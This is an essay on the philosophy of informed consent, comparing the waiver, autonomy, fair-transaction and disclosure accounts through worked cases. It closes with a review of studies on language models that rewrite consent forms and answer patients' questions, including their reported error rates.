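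Critics have gone further and argued that the waiver model tacitly relies on autonomy. The model begins with a patient's right that nobody cut into her body, which she holds even against a surgeon who would do her good. The natural explanation for this right is that it is her body and therefore her decision, which sounds a lot like respect for autonomy. Austin similarly notes that bodily integrity is one aspect of personal autonomy, so autonomy still matters in the model as a source of some of the rights that patients waive.

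Manson and O'Neill can accept this, since they need only deny that consent is always meant to protect autonomous choice. Some of the rights that people waive may rest on autonomy and others, such as the right not to be deceived, on something else, but a waiver works the same way for all of them. This position is reasonable, but it departs much less from the usual view than the title *Rethinking Informed Consent* suggests.

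Another criticism is that their account has the same fault they find in the disclosure model, which is that it asks more of doctors than doctors can deliver. It requires a surgeon to work out what each patient already knows, what she wants, what she expects of him and how she will interpret his words. Austin summarizes their view of informing in seven features, including that it is "referentially opaque and fertile." A surgeon with ten minutes could fail to meet this standard as easily as the old one. Ellen's consultation went well partly because the surgeon happened to ask about her plans.

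People follow these norms every day without studying the theory behind them, just as children learn to talk without a grammar book. Someone who asks a neighbor to feed their cat will mention that it bites, leave out the history of the breed, and notice if the neighbor looks confused. A doctor who misjudges what a patient knows can also correct the mistake in the next sentence. Checking whether doctors have met the norms is much harder for a hospital, because an administrator can count signatures but can't easily count relevant remarks. A hospital that adopted the waiver model might well end up using a checklist for it.

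### Deception and coercion

O'Neill argues that informed consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. She does not think consent is enough to make an act right. Surgery that has no medical purpose, or that is performed by someone unqualified, may be wrong even if the patient has agreed to it.

Her reasons against deception and coercion come from a theory she calls principled autonomy, which derives from Kant, who understood autonomy as giving laws to oneself. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'* contrasts this idea with the individualistic autonomy of most bioethics. Roughly, a person acts autonomously in Kant's sense if she acts on principles that everybody could adopt. A principle of coercion is supposed to fail this test because victims cannot act on it while someone is coercing them.

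Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, agrees that O'Neill has found a serious problem in how medical ethicists think about autonomy and consent, but argues that the wrongness of coercion does not follow from her theory. The derivation might fail because "Force treatment on people only when it will save their lives" looks like a principle that everybody could adopt, yet it would permit doctors to transfuse a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood. Wilson prefers to start from respect for persons as ends in themselves and a liberal commitment to letting people make certain kinds of decisions for themselves.

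Wilson's criticism does little to weaken the practical side of the model. O'Neill's 2003 paper explicitly leaves the deeper theory aside, and a doctor can agree that deceiving or coercing patients is wrong without settling why it is wrong. But Wilson's alternative gives a reason why the decision about Ellen's knee should be hers in the first place, which a ban on deception and coercion does not.

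The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent, which Eyal also wrote, raises other difficulties. In one, a doctor gives a patient an excellent explanation that has worked well with similar patients, then discovers that she has still misunderstood a crucial risk. Most people would say he should explain it again, but a rule against deception cannot account for this, since he has plainly not tried to deceive her. *Moving from ‘fully’ to ‘appropriately’ informed consent in genomics* likewise concludes that duties not to deceive or coerce cannot completely justify consent requirements.

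Here Manson and O'Neill can appeal to the idea of a transaction. The doctor is asking the patient for something, and she has not yet understood what. He should explain again for the same reason that anyone repeats a question when the answer shows that the listener misheard it.

They can deal with another of Eyal's cases in much the same way. A woman offers to donate a kidney because her family is threatening her. The surgeon has not threatened anybody, so if his only duty were to avoid coercing people, he could apparently take the kidney. But an answer she gives under threat does not waive his duty not to cut into her. In this case, the lack of a waiver seems to explain better than the ban on coercion why he may not operate.

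Eyal also considers the view that deception and coercion are wrong because of their bad consequences. Anyone who holds this view would usually have to count all bad consequences, including illness. A doctor could then often justify lying to a patient to save her health, because serious illness is usually worse than being deceived. O'Neill avoids this result by treating honesty as a duty that each doctor owes to each patient. Eyal then asks why a duty about one's own conduct would give courts such strong reasons to enforce it on other people. O'Neill could answer that courts are protecting the patient's rights, but that raises again the question of where those rights come from.

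Patients may want more from consent than protection against lies and threats. *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* contrasts the view that consent is just honest permission with a view closer to John Stuart Mill's, that consent enables patients to decide for themselves. It reports that patients preferred the second view. Their preference does not refute O'Neill, but a doctor who thinks he is only asking for permission should know that the patient may expect help with a decision.

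### Trust

O'Neill also thinks that consent can help to restore trust in medicine. In the book, she and Manson want people to place that trust intelligently, which depends on a workable system for holding doctors to account. Eyal examines a simplified version of the argument: medicine needs public trust, violations of consent endanger that trust, and so doctors should obtain consent. He does not attribute this exact version to any one author, and he raises eleven challenges to it.

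One of them concerns a patient who has refused a drug that would probably help her. While she is asleep, a nurse could slip the drug into her drip. Nobody outside the medical team would ever know, so public trust would not suffer, but the nurse would still wrong her. A defender might reply that such secrets sometimes come out, and that the public would then suspect doctors of doing this all the time. Eyal thinks this reply proves too much, because it would also imply that a clever egoist who depended on his reputation would never find it worthwhile to cheat anyone.

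The waiver model has a simpler explanation of what the nurse does wrong, though it doesn't involve trust. The patient had a right not to be drugged, and she refused to waive it when asked.

Trust is also a poor basis for consent rights because it focuses on the wrong people. If doctors respected a patient's unwise refusal only to keep the public's confidence, they would be letting her suffer for the sake of strangers who might need a doctor later. Patients with paranoid schizophrenia are often the most distrustful, so an argument from trust would seem to give them full consent rights even when they lack the capacity to decide.

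It is unclear whether asking for consent increases trust. Eyal cites evidence that patients who felt less involved in decisions were more likely to leave their doctor's practice within a year. In a focus group of African-American residents of the Washington area, several people wanted full and honest disclosure before a study began, and the group saw consent as a way to build trust with researchers. But a doctor who tells a patient to decide for herself may seem to be warning her against doctors, and a researcher who admits that the operation could make him rich may frighten her more than he reassures her. Public confidence in doctors fell after 1950, around the time people began to demand more accountability from them, but Eyal says only that the two may be linked. He leaves the net effect to empirical researchers, which seems right.

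O'Neill replies that consent procedures make institutions trustworthy, whether or not people then trust them. Eyal answers that this does not help with a crisis of trust, since many people distrust trustworthy doctors, and that hospitals might do more to end the crisis by manipulating the public into trusting them. If O'Neill rejects that because manipulation is wrong, she already has a reason, independent of trust, to require consent.

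She can probably accept this conclusion. Her 2003 paper bases the case for consent on the duties not to deceive or coerce, and trust could be a welcome result of honoring them. Eyal's last challenge also suggests that the duties come first. Medicine needs patients' trust largely because doctors may not force people to come in for checkups, so the argument from trust already assumes that doctors need permission. Sissela Bok, one of the writers Eyal criticizes, agrees in her reply, *Trust but verify*, that trust cannot justify consent requirements by itself, and adds that patients have every reason for "healthy scepticism."

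Eyal suggests that if any patient can easily check what doctors tell them by obtaining a full account of the facts, and can set off an investigation, doctors have a strong reason to behave well toward all patients, including the many who never ask. This is close to O'Neill's extendable information, and it would probably deter much abuse. But it would protect a patient who understood nothing just as well as one who understood everything. If preventing abuse were the only purpose of consent, Ellen would not need to know what the surgeon was going to do to her knee, as long as she could have found out.

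## Does valid consent require understanding or only a fair chance to understand?

Some philosophers think a doctor who has explained an operation honestly and clearly can usually rely on a patient's "yes," even if the patient understood little beyond what the operation is. Others hold that a patient who has misunderstood the main risks has not given valid consent, however well the doctor explained them.

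The question matters most in research, because so many volunteers misunderstand their trials. The main international guidelines list 26 kinds of information that researchers must provide, and require them to ensure that volunteers adequately understand it. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), the philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich point out that if valid consent required volunteers to understand all of this, a great many trials would be serious wrongs that someone ought to halt, yet hardly anyone has tried to halt them.

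Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts a donor must understand to give valid consent to a biobank. The panel agreed on a list, then learned that a third of potential donors had not understood everything on it, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to turn away donors who did not understand them. Perhaps these experts had never believed that the facts were necessary, or perhaps they relaxed their standard once they saw how many donors it would exclude.

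### Accounts that require understanding

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) hold that consent must be an autonomous authorization made with substantial understanding. Millum and Bromwich read them as requiring a patient to understand whatever she would consider relevant to her decision. She need not have learned it from the doctor.

The argument for requiring understanding is that a patient who authorizes an operation directs her own life, which she cannot do if she is badly wrong about what she is choosing. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* goes further and treats autonomous authorization as the basic meaning of informed consent. But a definition cannot settle whether a surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed without understanding.

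Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance makes people less autonomous. In his example, Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would refuse if she knew, because she won't store anything that belonged to a dictator. In one version Candace knows where the skis came from and hides it. In the other neither woman knows. Courtney has the same false belief in both versions, but Taylor thinks she lacks autonomy only in the first, because there Candace's deception gives her control of Courtney's decision. He still wants doctors to inform their patients, because he thinks consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. If he is right, Faden and Beauchamp could be correct that patients must understand but wrong about why.

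Another argument for requiring understanding is that if consent is successful communication between two people, the patient has to understand whatever the doctor must tell them. The legal scholar Alexander Capron similarly wrote that disclosure would otherwise be "pointless."

However, disclosure may have purposes other than comprehension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical form that lists every very serious risk and is so long that people understand less of it. If comprehension were all that mattered, researchers should leave some of these risks off the form. Most people would find that troubling, perhaps because a full list also lets outsiders hold the researchers to account.

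Bair (2026), in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, thinks that philosophers in this debate have asked what patients must understand and how well, but not what kind of thing understanding is. Hospitals treat it as a private mental state that follows from receiving information, which is close to the picture Manson and O'Neill attacked.

### Sreenivasan on the cost of requiring comprehension

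In 2003 the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* that comprehension is an aim of disclosure but not a condition of valid consent. Bromwich (2014) explains and criticizes this argument in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*. Sreenivasan first argues that many volunteers will never fully understand their trials, so requiring comprehension would endanger valuable research, and the justification for requiring it "had better be pretty impressive."

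Understanding lets volunteers protect their own interests, which is the obvious reason to require it. But their medical interests are already protected if an ethics committee has approved the trial, the drug has passed its first safety tests, and the likely benefits to the volunteers outweigh the risks. Sreenivasan concludes that a competent adult who has heard the relevant information and freely agrees has given "perfectly valid" consent, even if she is wrong about the balance of risk and benefit.

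Sreenivasan suspects that people have run together two duties of a researcher, to disclose information and to obtain voluntary consent. The researcher discloses in the hope that the volunteer will understand, but it does not follow that she has failed in either duty if the volunteer does not. He adds that the volunteer must at least know what it means to consent and have a basic idea of what will happen to her, for instance that she will get injections.

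Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit his description. A trial that compares two standard treatments when doctors disagree about which is better looks no riskier than ordinary care, since a patient might have received either one from her own doctor. But researchers may add blood tests, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures to collect data, and these do nothing for the patient. The few studies without such extras mostly record the results of ordinary treatment. Patients in those studies are right to think that their care is meant for their benefit, so Bromwich sees no misconception to excuse.

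This reply is only partly convincing. A trial can be slightly riskier than ordinary care and still do a volunteer more good than harm. A volunteer might also benefit from a trial while wrongly believing that her doctor chose the drug for her.

A deeper problem with Sreenivasan's argument is that it infers a volunteer's consent from her interests. A blood transfusion would serve the medical interests of a Jehovah's Witness, but that does not make it permissible when she has refused it. If a trial is good for its volunteers, their ignorance is less likely to hurt them, but it does not follow that they have permitted the researchers to do anything.

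### The fair transaction model

Miller and Wertheimer argue in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) that the validity of consent depends on how the researcher has treated the volunteer. A tribute to Wertheimer from PRIM&R, an American research ethics organization, uses two depression trials to explain the model (*From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance*).

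In one trial, researchers compare two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. They explain clearly that they will assign the treatments at random, but some patients still think a doctor will pick the better one for them. Miller and Wertheimer hold that these patients' consent is valid because they joined freely after a proper explanation, the trial is a reasonable choice for them, and turning them away would be disrespectful. In a second trial, patients receive either an experimental antidepressant or a placebo. A patient with the same misconception fails to realize that she may go without any active treatment, so her consent is invalid.

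So fairness requires more effort when the volunteer stands to lose more. Researchers should always explain a study in plain language and be reasonably confident that people have understood. But strict testing of comprehension in a low-risk study would unfairly burden both researchers and volunteers who want to take part. Miller and Wertheimer also object that the autonomy standard doesn't give researchers fair notice of when they may treat a volunteer's consent as valid.

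The director of PRIM&R admired the paper but was not persuaded that the importance of people knowing they are in research should depend on the risk. The objection seems right, because people can care about being research subjects for reasons other than safety. The donor who objected to helping develop an abortion drug, for example, faced no medical risk from the study.

The appeal to researchers' interests is also weaker than it looks. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith may have done nothing wrong, but the bicycle still belongs to the person it was stolen from. A researcher who took every reasonable step may likewise be blameless even if the volunteer never gave valid consent. Fairness to the researcher is a good reason not to punish her, but it is harder to see how fairness could change what the volunteer has permitted.

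### Bromwich and Millum's two drug trials

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue that the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent a kind of fraud. They imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

In the first case, nobody has discovered C or D. The researcher tells a volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. The volunteer understands all of this and agrees to take the drug. His consent seems valid.

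The second case differs only in that the researcher knows about C and does not mention it. She tells the volunteer about A and B and says that there may be unknown risks. He understands and agrees, but this time his consent seems invalid.

Both volunteers are competent, nobody has threatened either of them, and they understand the same things about the drug. Some risks went unmentioned in both cases, so that can't be the problem. Bromwich and Millum conclude that the second consent fails because the researcher, by choosing which facts the volunteer got to consider, took control of a decision that belonged to him.

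A researcher commits what has been called fraudulent disclosure if she asks for permission while knowingly withholding or misrepresenting something that she has reason to think would matter to the volunteer's decision. This applies even if she means no harm and, for example, only wants to spare him worry.

A defender of the understanding requirement could answer that the two volunteers do not understand quite the same things. Each presumably assumes that the researcher has told him about every serious risk she knows of, and only the first is right. But the second is wrong only because the researcher hid a risk, so her conduct still has to be part of the explanation.

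Bromwich and Millum also present their opponents with a dilemma. If a volunteer must understand every fact that bears on his interests or his decision, nobody could consent to research, because researchers run trials to discover some of those facts. If he must understand only the relevant facts the researcher happens to know, consent is possible, but this is a strange rule about understanding. Whether he knows what he is agreeing to depends on what is in his mind and what will happen to him, not on what the researcher knows.

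A further case involves incompetence rather than fraud. The researcher discloses everything she knows, but she has missed reports of risk D that her colleagues have all read. She has failed in her professional duty to keep up and has wronged the volunteer. But she gained no control over his decision, so Bromwich and Millum think his consent may still be valid. If she had avoided the reports on purpose, they would count that as illegitimate control.

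In the 2021 paper they turn this into a rule. A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in words he can follow. They give the example of a form that describes headaches after a lumbar puncture as rare and easily treated, when up to a third of patients get them. A researcher who explains a study in English to someone who speaks only Spanish controls his decision as surely as if she had said nothing. The same is true of a researcher who knows that volunteers commonly mistake research for treatment but doesn't change how she explains her trials.

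The volunteer himself needs to understand much less. He has to know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and the patient thinks she is asking whether there was bad traffic on the highway, his "yes" is not consent to the blood draw. But Millum and Bromwich think a person who knows what the act is can consent without knowing its risks, since volunteers in early trials do so all the time.

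This last step does not follow. A volunteer who hears that a drug may have undiscovered risks knows that he is taking a risk, while a patient who believes that an operation is perfectly safe does not. The volunteer's case shows that people can accept risks nobody can describe to them, but not that someone can permit a dangerous operation while having no idea that it is dangerous.

### Understanding the act and understanding its context

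Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), thinks each side is partly right. He distinguishes understanding the act itself (for example, that a surgeon will remove the prostate) from understanding its context, which includes the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. He argues for separate conditions on what the doctor must do and what the patient must know.

The first concerns the help that doctors owe patients. Officials who dig up hazardous waste have to warn pedestrians. If they don't, and a man gets hurt taking a shortcut across the site, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that he chose to walk there. Dougherty thinks that doctors have a similar duty to put patients in a good position to decide. If a patient agrees because his doctor failed in this duty, the doctor cannot rely on his agreement. In one of Dougherty's examples, a patient signs a form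 for prostate surgery without hearing that it will make him sterile. He would have refused if he had known, so his consent is invalid.

The duty to inform covers only what a doctor can reasonably do. A researcher who gave someone a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned about radiation, but one in 2000 could have. A breach of this duty invalidates consent only if it explains why the patient agreed. If the missing fact would not have changed the patient's decision, the doctor was negligent but did not act against the patient's will.

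Nearly everyone agrees that a patient must at least understand the act they are consenting to. Dougherty tests this requirement with an example in which Taylor asks permission to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees, apparently without knowing what it will be. One answer is that Cameron has a rough idea of the sorts of thing friends do as surprises, and has permitted any of those. That would explain why Cameron could still complain if the surprise were a punch in the face. Dougherty makes the example harder by supposing that Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl up, which Cameron never knew could happen. He leans toward keeping the requirement but thinks the case for it is weaker than people have assumed.

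He argues for the requirement to understand context with the story of a refugee trapped in a mortar-damaged shelter. A medic could pull the refugee out now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers, who would do it safely, but with a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. The medic could also prop up the building with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, and the medic's gestures convey only the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

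The medic has been as helpful as possible and hidden nothing, and the refugee understands the act. But Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee knows nothing about the paralysis or the other options. The medic should therefore do whatever is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious.

Bromwich and Millum could reply that the refugee did consent, and that the medic should still wait if waiting is clearly better. Their answer differs from Dougherty's when the best course depends on the refugee's own priorities, since some people would risk death to avoid paralysis and others would not. An informed choice would settle the matter. But if the refugee does not know there is a choice to make, the medic cannot learn those priorities from a thumbs-up, which favors Dougherty's view.

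He does not require patients to understand everything that doctors must disclose, because some duties of disclosure exist for the sake of the public. He imagines a politician who illegally conceals a donation and then goes to dinner at a neighbor's home. The neighbor would not have invited him if she had known about the donation. The politician has broken a duty to disclose, but he is not trespassing. Likewise, researchers may have to declare who pays for a trial, even though most volunteers could ignore this and still give valid consent. But if a tobacco company is paying, ignoring this would invalidate the consent of a volunteer who wants nothing to do with such companies.

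### Five cases

Ellen knows that she is having a knee operation but has not understood the risks or the alternatives. Her doctor stated the facts but did not check whether she understood them.

Bromwich and Millum describe Dawn, who has asthma and sees an advertisement for a study of how genes affect people's response to a common asthma drug. The study involves a few hospital visits and pays up to $260. The consent form is easy to read, but after two minutes she gets bored and goes back to watching television. When the researcher, Dr. Abrams, offers to answer questions, Dawn does not admit that she skipped the form and asks only when they can start.

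At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn in 1963, researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how fast a weakened body would reject them. The doctor who obtained most of the consents called the injections a skin test for immunity and said a lump would form and disappear within a few weeks. He did not say that this was an experiment or mention cancer, a word the researchers thought would cause needless fear.

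The fourth patient is a surgeon who needs an operation she performs every week. Her own surgeon tells her nothing about it. The fifth is Bromwich and Millum's Gabriel, an educated man who has taken part in half a dozen trials. Dr. Chang, whom he knows well, offers to explain a study of physical therapy for osteoarthritis. He tells her he trusts her judgment more than his own and asks to sign the consent form.

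| Test | Ellen | Dawn | Brooklyn patients | Expert told nothing | Gabriel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous authorization | Invalid | Invalid, unless the advertisement taught her enough | Invalid | Valid | Invalid, unless declining information is an exception |
| Successful communication | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid if read strictly | Invalid |
| Sreenivasan | Probably valid | Probably valid | Invalid | Unclear | Probably valid |
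| Fair transaction | Doubtful, given the risks of surgery | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Bromwich and Millum | Valid if she could have followed the explanation | Valid if the disclosure was proper | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Dougherty | Invalid if she missed the main risks | Valid if she has a rough idea of the risks | Invalid | Valid | Valid if he has a rough idea of the risks |

Bromwich and Millum themselves discuss Dawn, Gabriel and the Brooklyn patients. Most of the other verdicts come from applying each test to the facts and could change with the details.

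The Brooklyn injections fail all the tests, but for different reasons. Faden and Beauchamp would object that the patients did not understand what they were agreeing to. For Bromwich and Millum, the researchers' fear that the word "cancer" would alarm patients is evidence that the researchers should have used it.

A patient who is an expert on her own operation is a problem for any account that always requires disclosure. It would be odd to call her consent invalid because nobody told her about risks she already understood. Supporters of autonomous authorization take her case as evidence that understanding is what matters. But Bromwich and Millum can also accept her consent, because she would not expect to be told what she obviously knows. Her surgeon would still have to mention anything unusual about her own case.

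Dawn and Ellen both skipped a form, but Dawn could easily have read hers, and she misled Dr. Abrams about it. She can hardly complain that he withheld information from her. Ellen's operation is riskier, and her doctor did less to help. If she does not know that a serious infection could make her lose the new joint, Dougherty's verdict seems the most plausible. Her doctor may have met his legal duty, but she has not yet decided to take that risk.

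These verdicts rest on the same tests for care and research, but the bioethicist Jansen has proposed separate models for the two. One reason to separate them is that a doctor is supposed to recommend what is best for his patient, so she can rely on his advice in a way that a volunteer cannot rely on a trial. But some surgery is far more dangerous than Dawn's asthma study, and a patient facing it has at least as much need to understand the risks. Calling a procedure "care" should therefore not by itself lower the standard.

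### Where Manson and O'Neill stand

Readers disagree about which of these views Manson and O'Neill hold. Dougherty lists them as requiring successful communication, so that patients must understand whatever doctors must disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites their book to support the view that the point of disclosure is comprehension, but it also cites an earlier passage for an argument that patients need only ready access to information in case they suspect abuse.

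Dougherty himself quotes a passage that fits the second reading better, in which Manson and O'Neill write that a patient may reasonably infer that a clinician is trustworthy "even if the patient does not understand what is disclosed." But the passage is about how disclosure affects trust, and a patient can have good reason to trust a doctor without having permitted anything.

The two readings are compatible if they apply to different information. A patient cannot answer a request that she has not understood, so she must understand which right the surgeon is asking her to waive, and for what. Further detail can go in a leaflet for her to read if she wants it. This fits O'Neill's proposal to give patients a limited amount of accurate information that they can extend. It would place O'Neill and Manson closer to Millum and Bromwich than to Faden and Beauchamp. Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding,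 Communication, and Consent* requires a shared understanding of how the permission changes things between the two people.

It remains unclear whether a surgeon should state the main risks of surgery when asking for consent or can leave them to the leaflet. Manson and O'Neill's norm of relevance suggests that the surgeon should state them. If a surgeon asks to replace a patient's knee and she doesn't know that she could lose the new joint, he has left out something she needs to know to answer him.

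### Declining information

Under *Montgomery*, patients who do not want to know the risks may decline to discuss them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that valid consent requires autonomy and that autonomy requires understanding. Taylor quotes the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, who held that a person who chooses to remain ignorant of relevant information is "following a path without autonomy." Taylor notes that Rhodes need not think the choice to remain ignorant is itself less autonomous. He quotes Jason Hanna as saying that this stronger claim would imply that nobody can ever voluntarily choose not to inform herself, which seems false. People sensibly make such choices every day, such as when they let a mechanic decide how to fix their brakes.

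A defender of autonomous authorization could say that Gabriel autonomously decided to rely on Dr. Chang. This is a large concession, because it means he can authorize a study without understanding it, as long as he knows whom he is trusting and understands that he is leaving the judgment to her.

Bromwich and Millum attach conditions to Gabriel's case: Dr. Chang deserves his trust, he is capable of understanding the study, and she has made clear that she is willing to explain it. A researcher also may not cause the ignorance herself. They imagine a researcher who has signed a lucrative contract not to reveal a drug's risks. She tells volunteers that she is withholding the risks and lets them decide whether they can choose sensibly without that information. Her openness does not excuse her, because she should not have signed the contract.

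Dougherty argues that patients can take responsibility for not knowing the details of minor side effects, but not for having no idea that serious risks or alternatives exist. So a patient who says "spare me the details" before heart surgery can give valid consent if she knows she might die. Her surgeon might tell her only that the operation is dangerous, that there is another option, and that he will explain more whenever she likes.

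### Explaining again

A patient who tries to understand and fails is in a different position from Gabriel, and a doctor who notices the patient's mistake should usually explain again.

Dougherty can account for this, because what counts as reasonable help depends on what the doctor knows. An information sheet may be enough for an ordinary volunteer in a low-risk study. Once a volunteer says she cannot follow it, the researcher should talk her through it. Defenders of autonomy have a simpler reason to try again, which is that the patient does not yet understand.

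This seems to reward doctors who never check. A surgeon who uses teach-back may discover a misunderstanding he must then correct, while a colleague who asks nothing can go on believing that his patient has understood. We can avoid this by counting some checking as part of reasonable help, at least when the risks are serious. Comprehension studies support this, since no surgeon who knows their results can assume that his patients have understood.

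A doctor does not have to keep explaining indefinitely. Dougherty allows that a patient who still cannot grasp some fact may accept the risk of not knowing it. A novice diver who has never heard of water pressure can know that something might go wrong, and roughly how likely and how bad it would be, even though the diver cannot accept the dangers of pressure specifically. Similarly, a patient who cannot follow what a drug does to the liver can still understand that it carries a small chance of serious harm.

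The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Arnon Keren and Ori Lev's related view that consent can remain valid if the patient knows she understands poorly and withholds judgment accordingly. On that view, a patient who says "I don't really follow, but I know it could go badly" is in a better position than one who confidently believes that an infection would mean a week of antibiotics. The doctor's most urgent task is then to correct false beliefs, and he can leave some gaps in the patient's understanding.

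### Why an uninformed refusal binds

Sreenivasan also compared consent with refusal. Everyone accepts that a volunteer may turn down a trial for a foolish or mistaken reason. He thought an ignorant decision to join should count as much as an ignorant refusal if independent reviewers have judged that the trial would benefit her.

Bromwich answers that refusal and consent do different things. A patient starts with a right that nobody intrude on her body. If she refuses an operation, she keeps that right, and the surgeon still has a duty not to cut. She may lose a benefit, but he does not wrong her by leaving her alone. If she agrees, she is trying to change what he may do, and she can do that only if she has some understanding of the change. If she lacks that understanding and he operates anyway, he intrudes on her body without permission.

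The same reasoning applies to patients with limited capacity. Dougherty describes someone too drunk to give valid consent to an anti-nausea drug. Hospital staff might give it to him for his own good if he asks, but it does not follow that they could force him to take it if he refuses. Likewise, although the trapped refugee's thumbs-up could not authorize the medic to move the refugee, a thumbs-down would have made the move harder to justify.

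A refusal can still lose some of its force when it rests on a mistake. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Dougherty agrees with Mill that a bystander may hold him back. The man has not refused, since nobody has asked him. But suppose he shouts "Don't touch me!" because he thinks the bridge is sound. Many people would still grab his arm, and some philosophers have defended forced medical care in somewhat similar cases.

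Bromwich's argument explains why the surgeon still has a duty not to operate when a patient refuses out of ignorance, but not why nothing could ever outweigh that duty. The rule should be stricter in hospitals than at the bridge, partly because surgery is a far greater intrusion than a hand on the arm, and partly because doctors who could override any refusal they judged mistaken would soon override patients who merely disagreed with them. If there is time, the surgeon should find out why the patient is refusing and correct any mistake. He may not operate if she still refuses.

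## AI systems that explain treatment and collect consent

Surgeons have little time to explain an operation again to a patient who has misunderstood it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce explanations at any hour and in many languages. A hospital could use one to rewrite Ellen's consent form in plain words, answer her questions while she is at home, or conduct the whole consent conversation and file a record of it. A surgeon can check a rewritten form before any patient sees it, but not a chatbot's answers, which reach the patient immediately.

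Research on these uses is recent. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a 2025 review, lists only one study of a consent chatbot from before ChatGPT. That chatbot was scripted, and its users liked controlling the pace. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from a search that ended in February 2025. Researchers graded answers to patients' questions in 18 of the studies and examined consent documents in ten. AI took part in obtaining consent in only five.

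### Rewriting the form

Researchers mostly judge a rewritten form by its reading grade, an estimate of the American school grade a reader needs. The grade fell in four of the five comparisons that Dababneh and colleagues tabulate, in the best case from 11.3 to 6.0. Gondode and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for leaflets on four common pain medicines. ChatGPT's versions were harder to read than the British Pain Society's, at grade 10.2 instead of 8.3, and more positive in tone, which a patient may take as a sign that the risks are small.

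*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 simplified consent forms from 15 academic medical centers, lowering their median reading grade level from 13.9 to 8.9. It also describes a Korean study of consent to liver surgery in which a language model shortened the sentences and improved two readability scores, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower than the originals.

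The two results are compatible, because a reading grade depends on the length of sentences and words, not their meaning. Deleting "not" from "the nerve may not heal" reverses the meaning but slightly lowers the grade. A model can also lower a form's grade by dropping a risk that is hard to explain.

How AI-written consent forms compare with human-written ones depends on who the human writers are. Vaira and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 wrote more comprehensive forms than a first-year resident in oral surgery did. GPT-4's forms scored 17 and the resident's 20 on an index that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so most patients would have struggled with either.

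None of the rewriting studies that Koliou and colleagues reviewed showed that patients understood more. Machine rewriting probably has the same limits as human rewriting but costs less. Judging by START and the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, it will mainly help patients who have nobody to ask. Rewriting changes only the disclosure. If a clinician compares the new form with the old one, the surgeon can vouch for it as for any leaflet.

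### Answering the patient's questions

A chatbot comes close to O'Neill's proposal that patients be able to extend the information they receive as far as they like. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, tested one in a study of 36 patients awaiting a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor explained the operation to each patient. The first 12 then asked the doctor their questions. For the next 12, the doctor typed the questions into GPT-4o and read out its answers word for word. For the last 12, GPT-4o could also look up passages in a document about the hospital's procedures, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

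| | Doctor | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with hospital document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from 12 patients | 20 | 39 | 52 |
| Average length of an answer | not reported | 283 words | 91 words |
| Answers containing errors | not graded | 15 (38%) | 5 (10%) |

Patients who had the chatbot along with the document asked more than twice as many questions as those who had only the doctor. They may have been less afraid of wasting someone's time, or curious about the chatbot. The researchers assigned patients in order of arrival rather than at random, so the groups could also have differed in other ways.

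The researchers had told the second chatbot to use only the hospital's document. Four of its five errors were answers to questions the document did not cover, when it should have replied that it did not know. The doctors classed one of the plain chatbot's errors and two of the second chatbot's as "alarming", but these numbers are too small to show whether the document helped prevent the worst errors. In one alarming case, a patient asked what doctors do about a dislocated hip. The chatbot described taking an X-ray or an MRI scan after putting the joint back, but doctors must take an X-ray beforehand to rule out a fracture. Few patients could have spotted the mistake. The doctors in the room corrected it before the session ended, but a patient at home would have had nobody to correct it.

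After asking their questions, all three groups were about equally satisfied with how well informed they were, including the group that had heard errors in more than a third of its answers. Donner and colleagues did not test what the patients had understood. When asked to choose between a doctor with poorer information and a chatbot with better information, all three groups leaned slightly or moderately toward the doctor.

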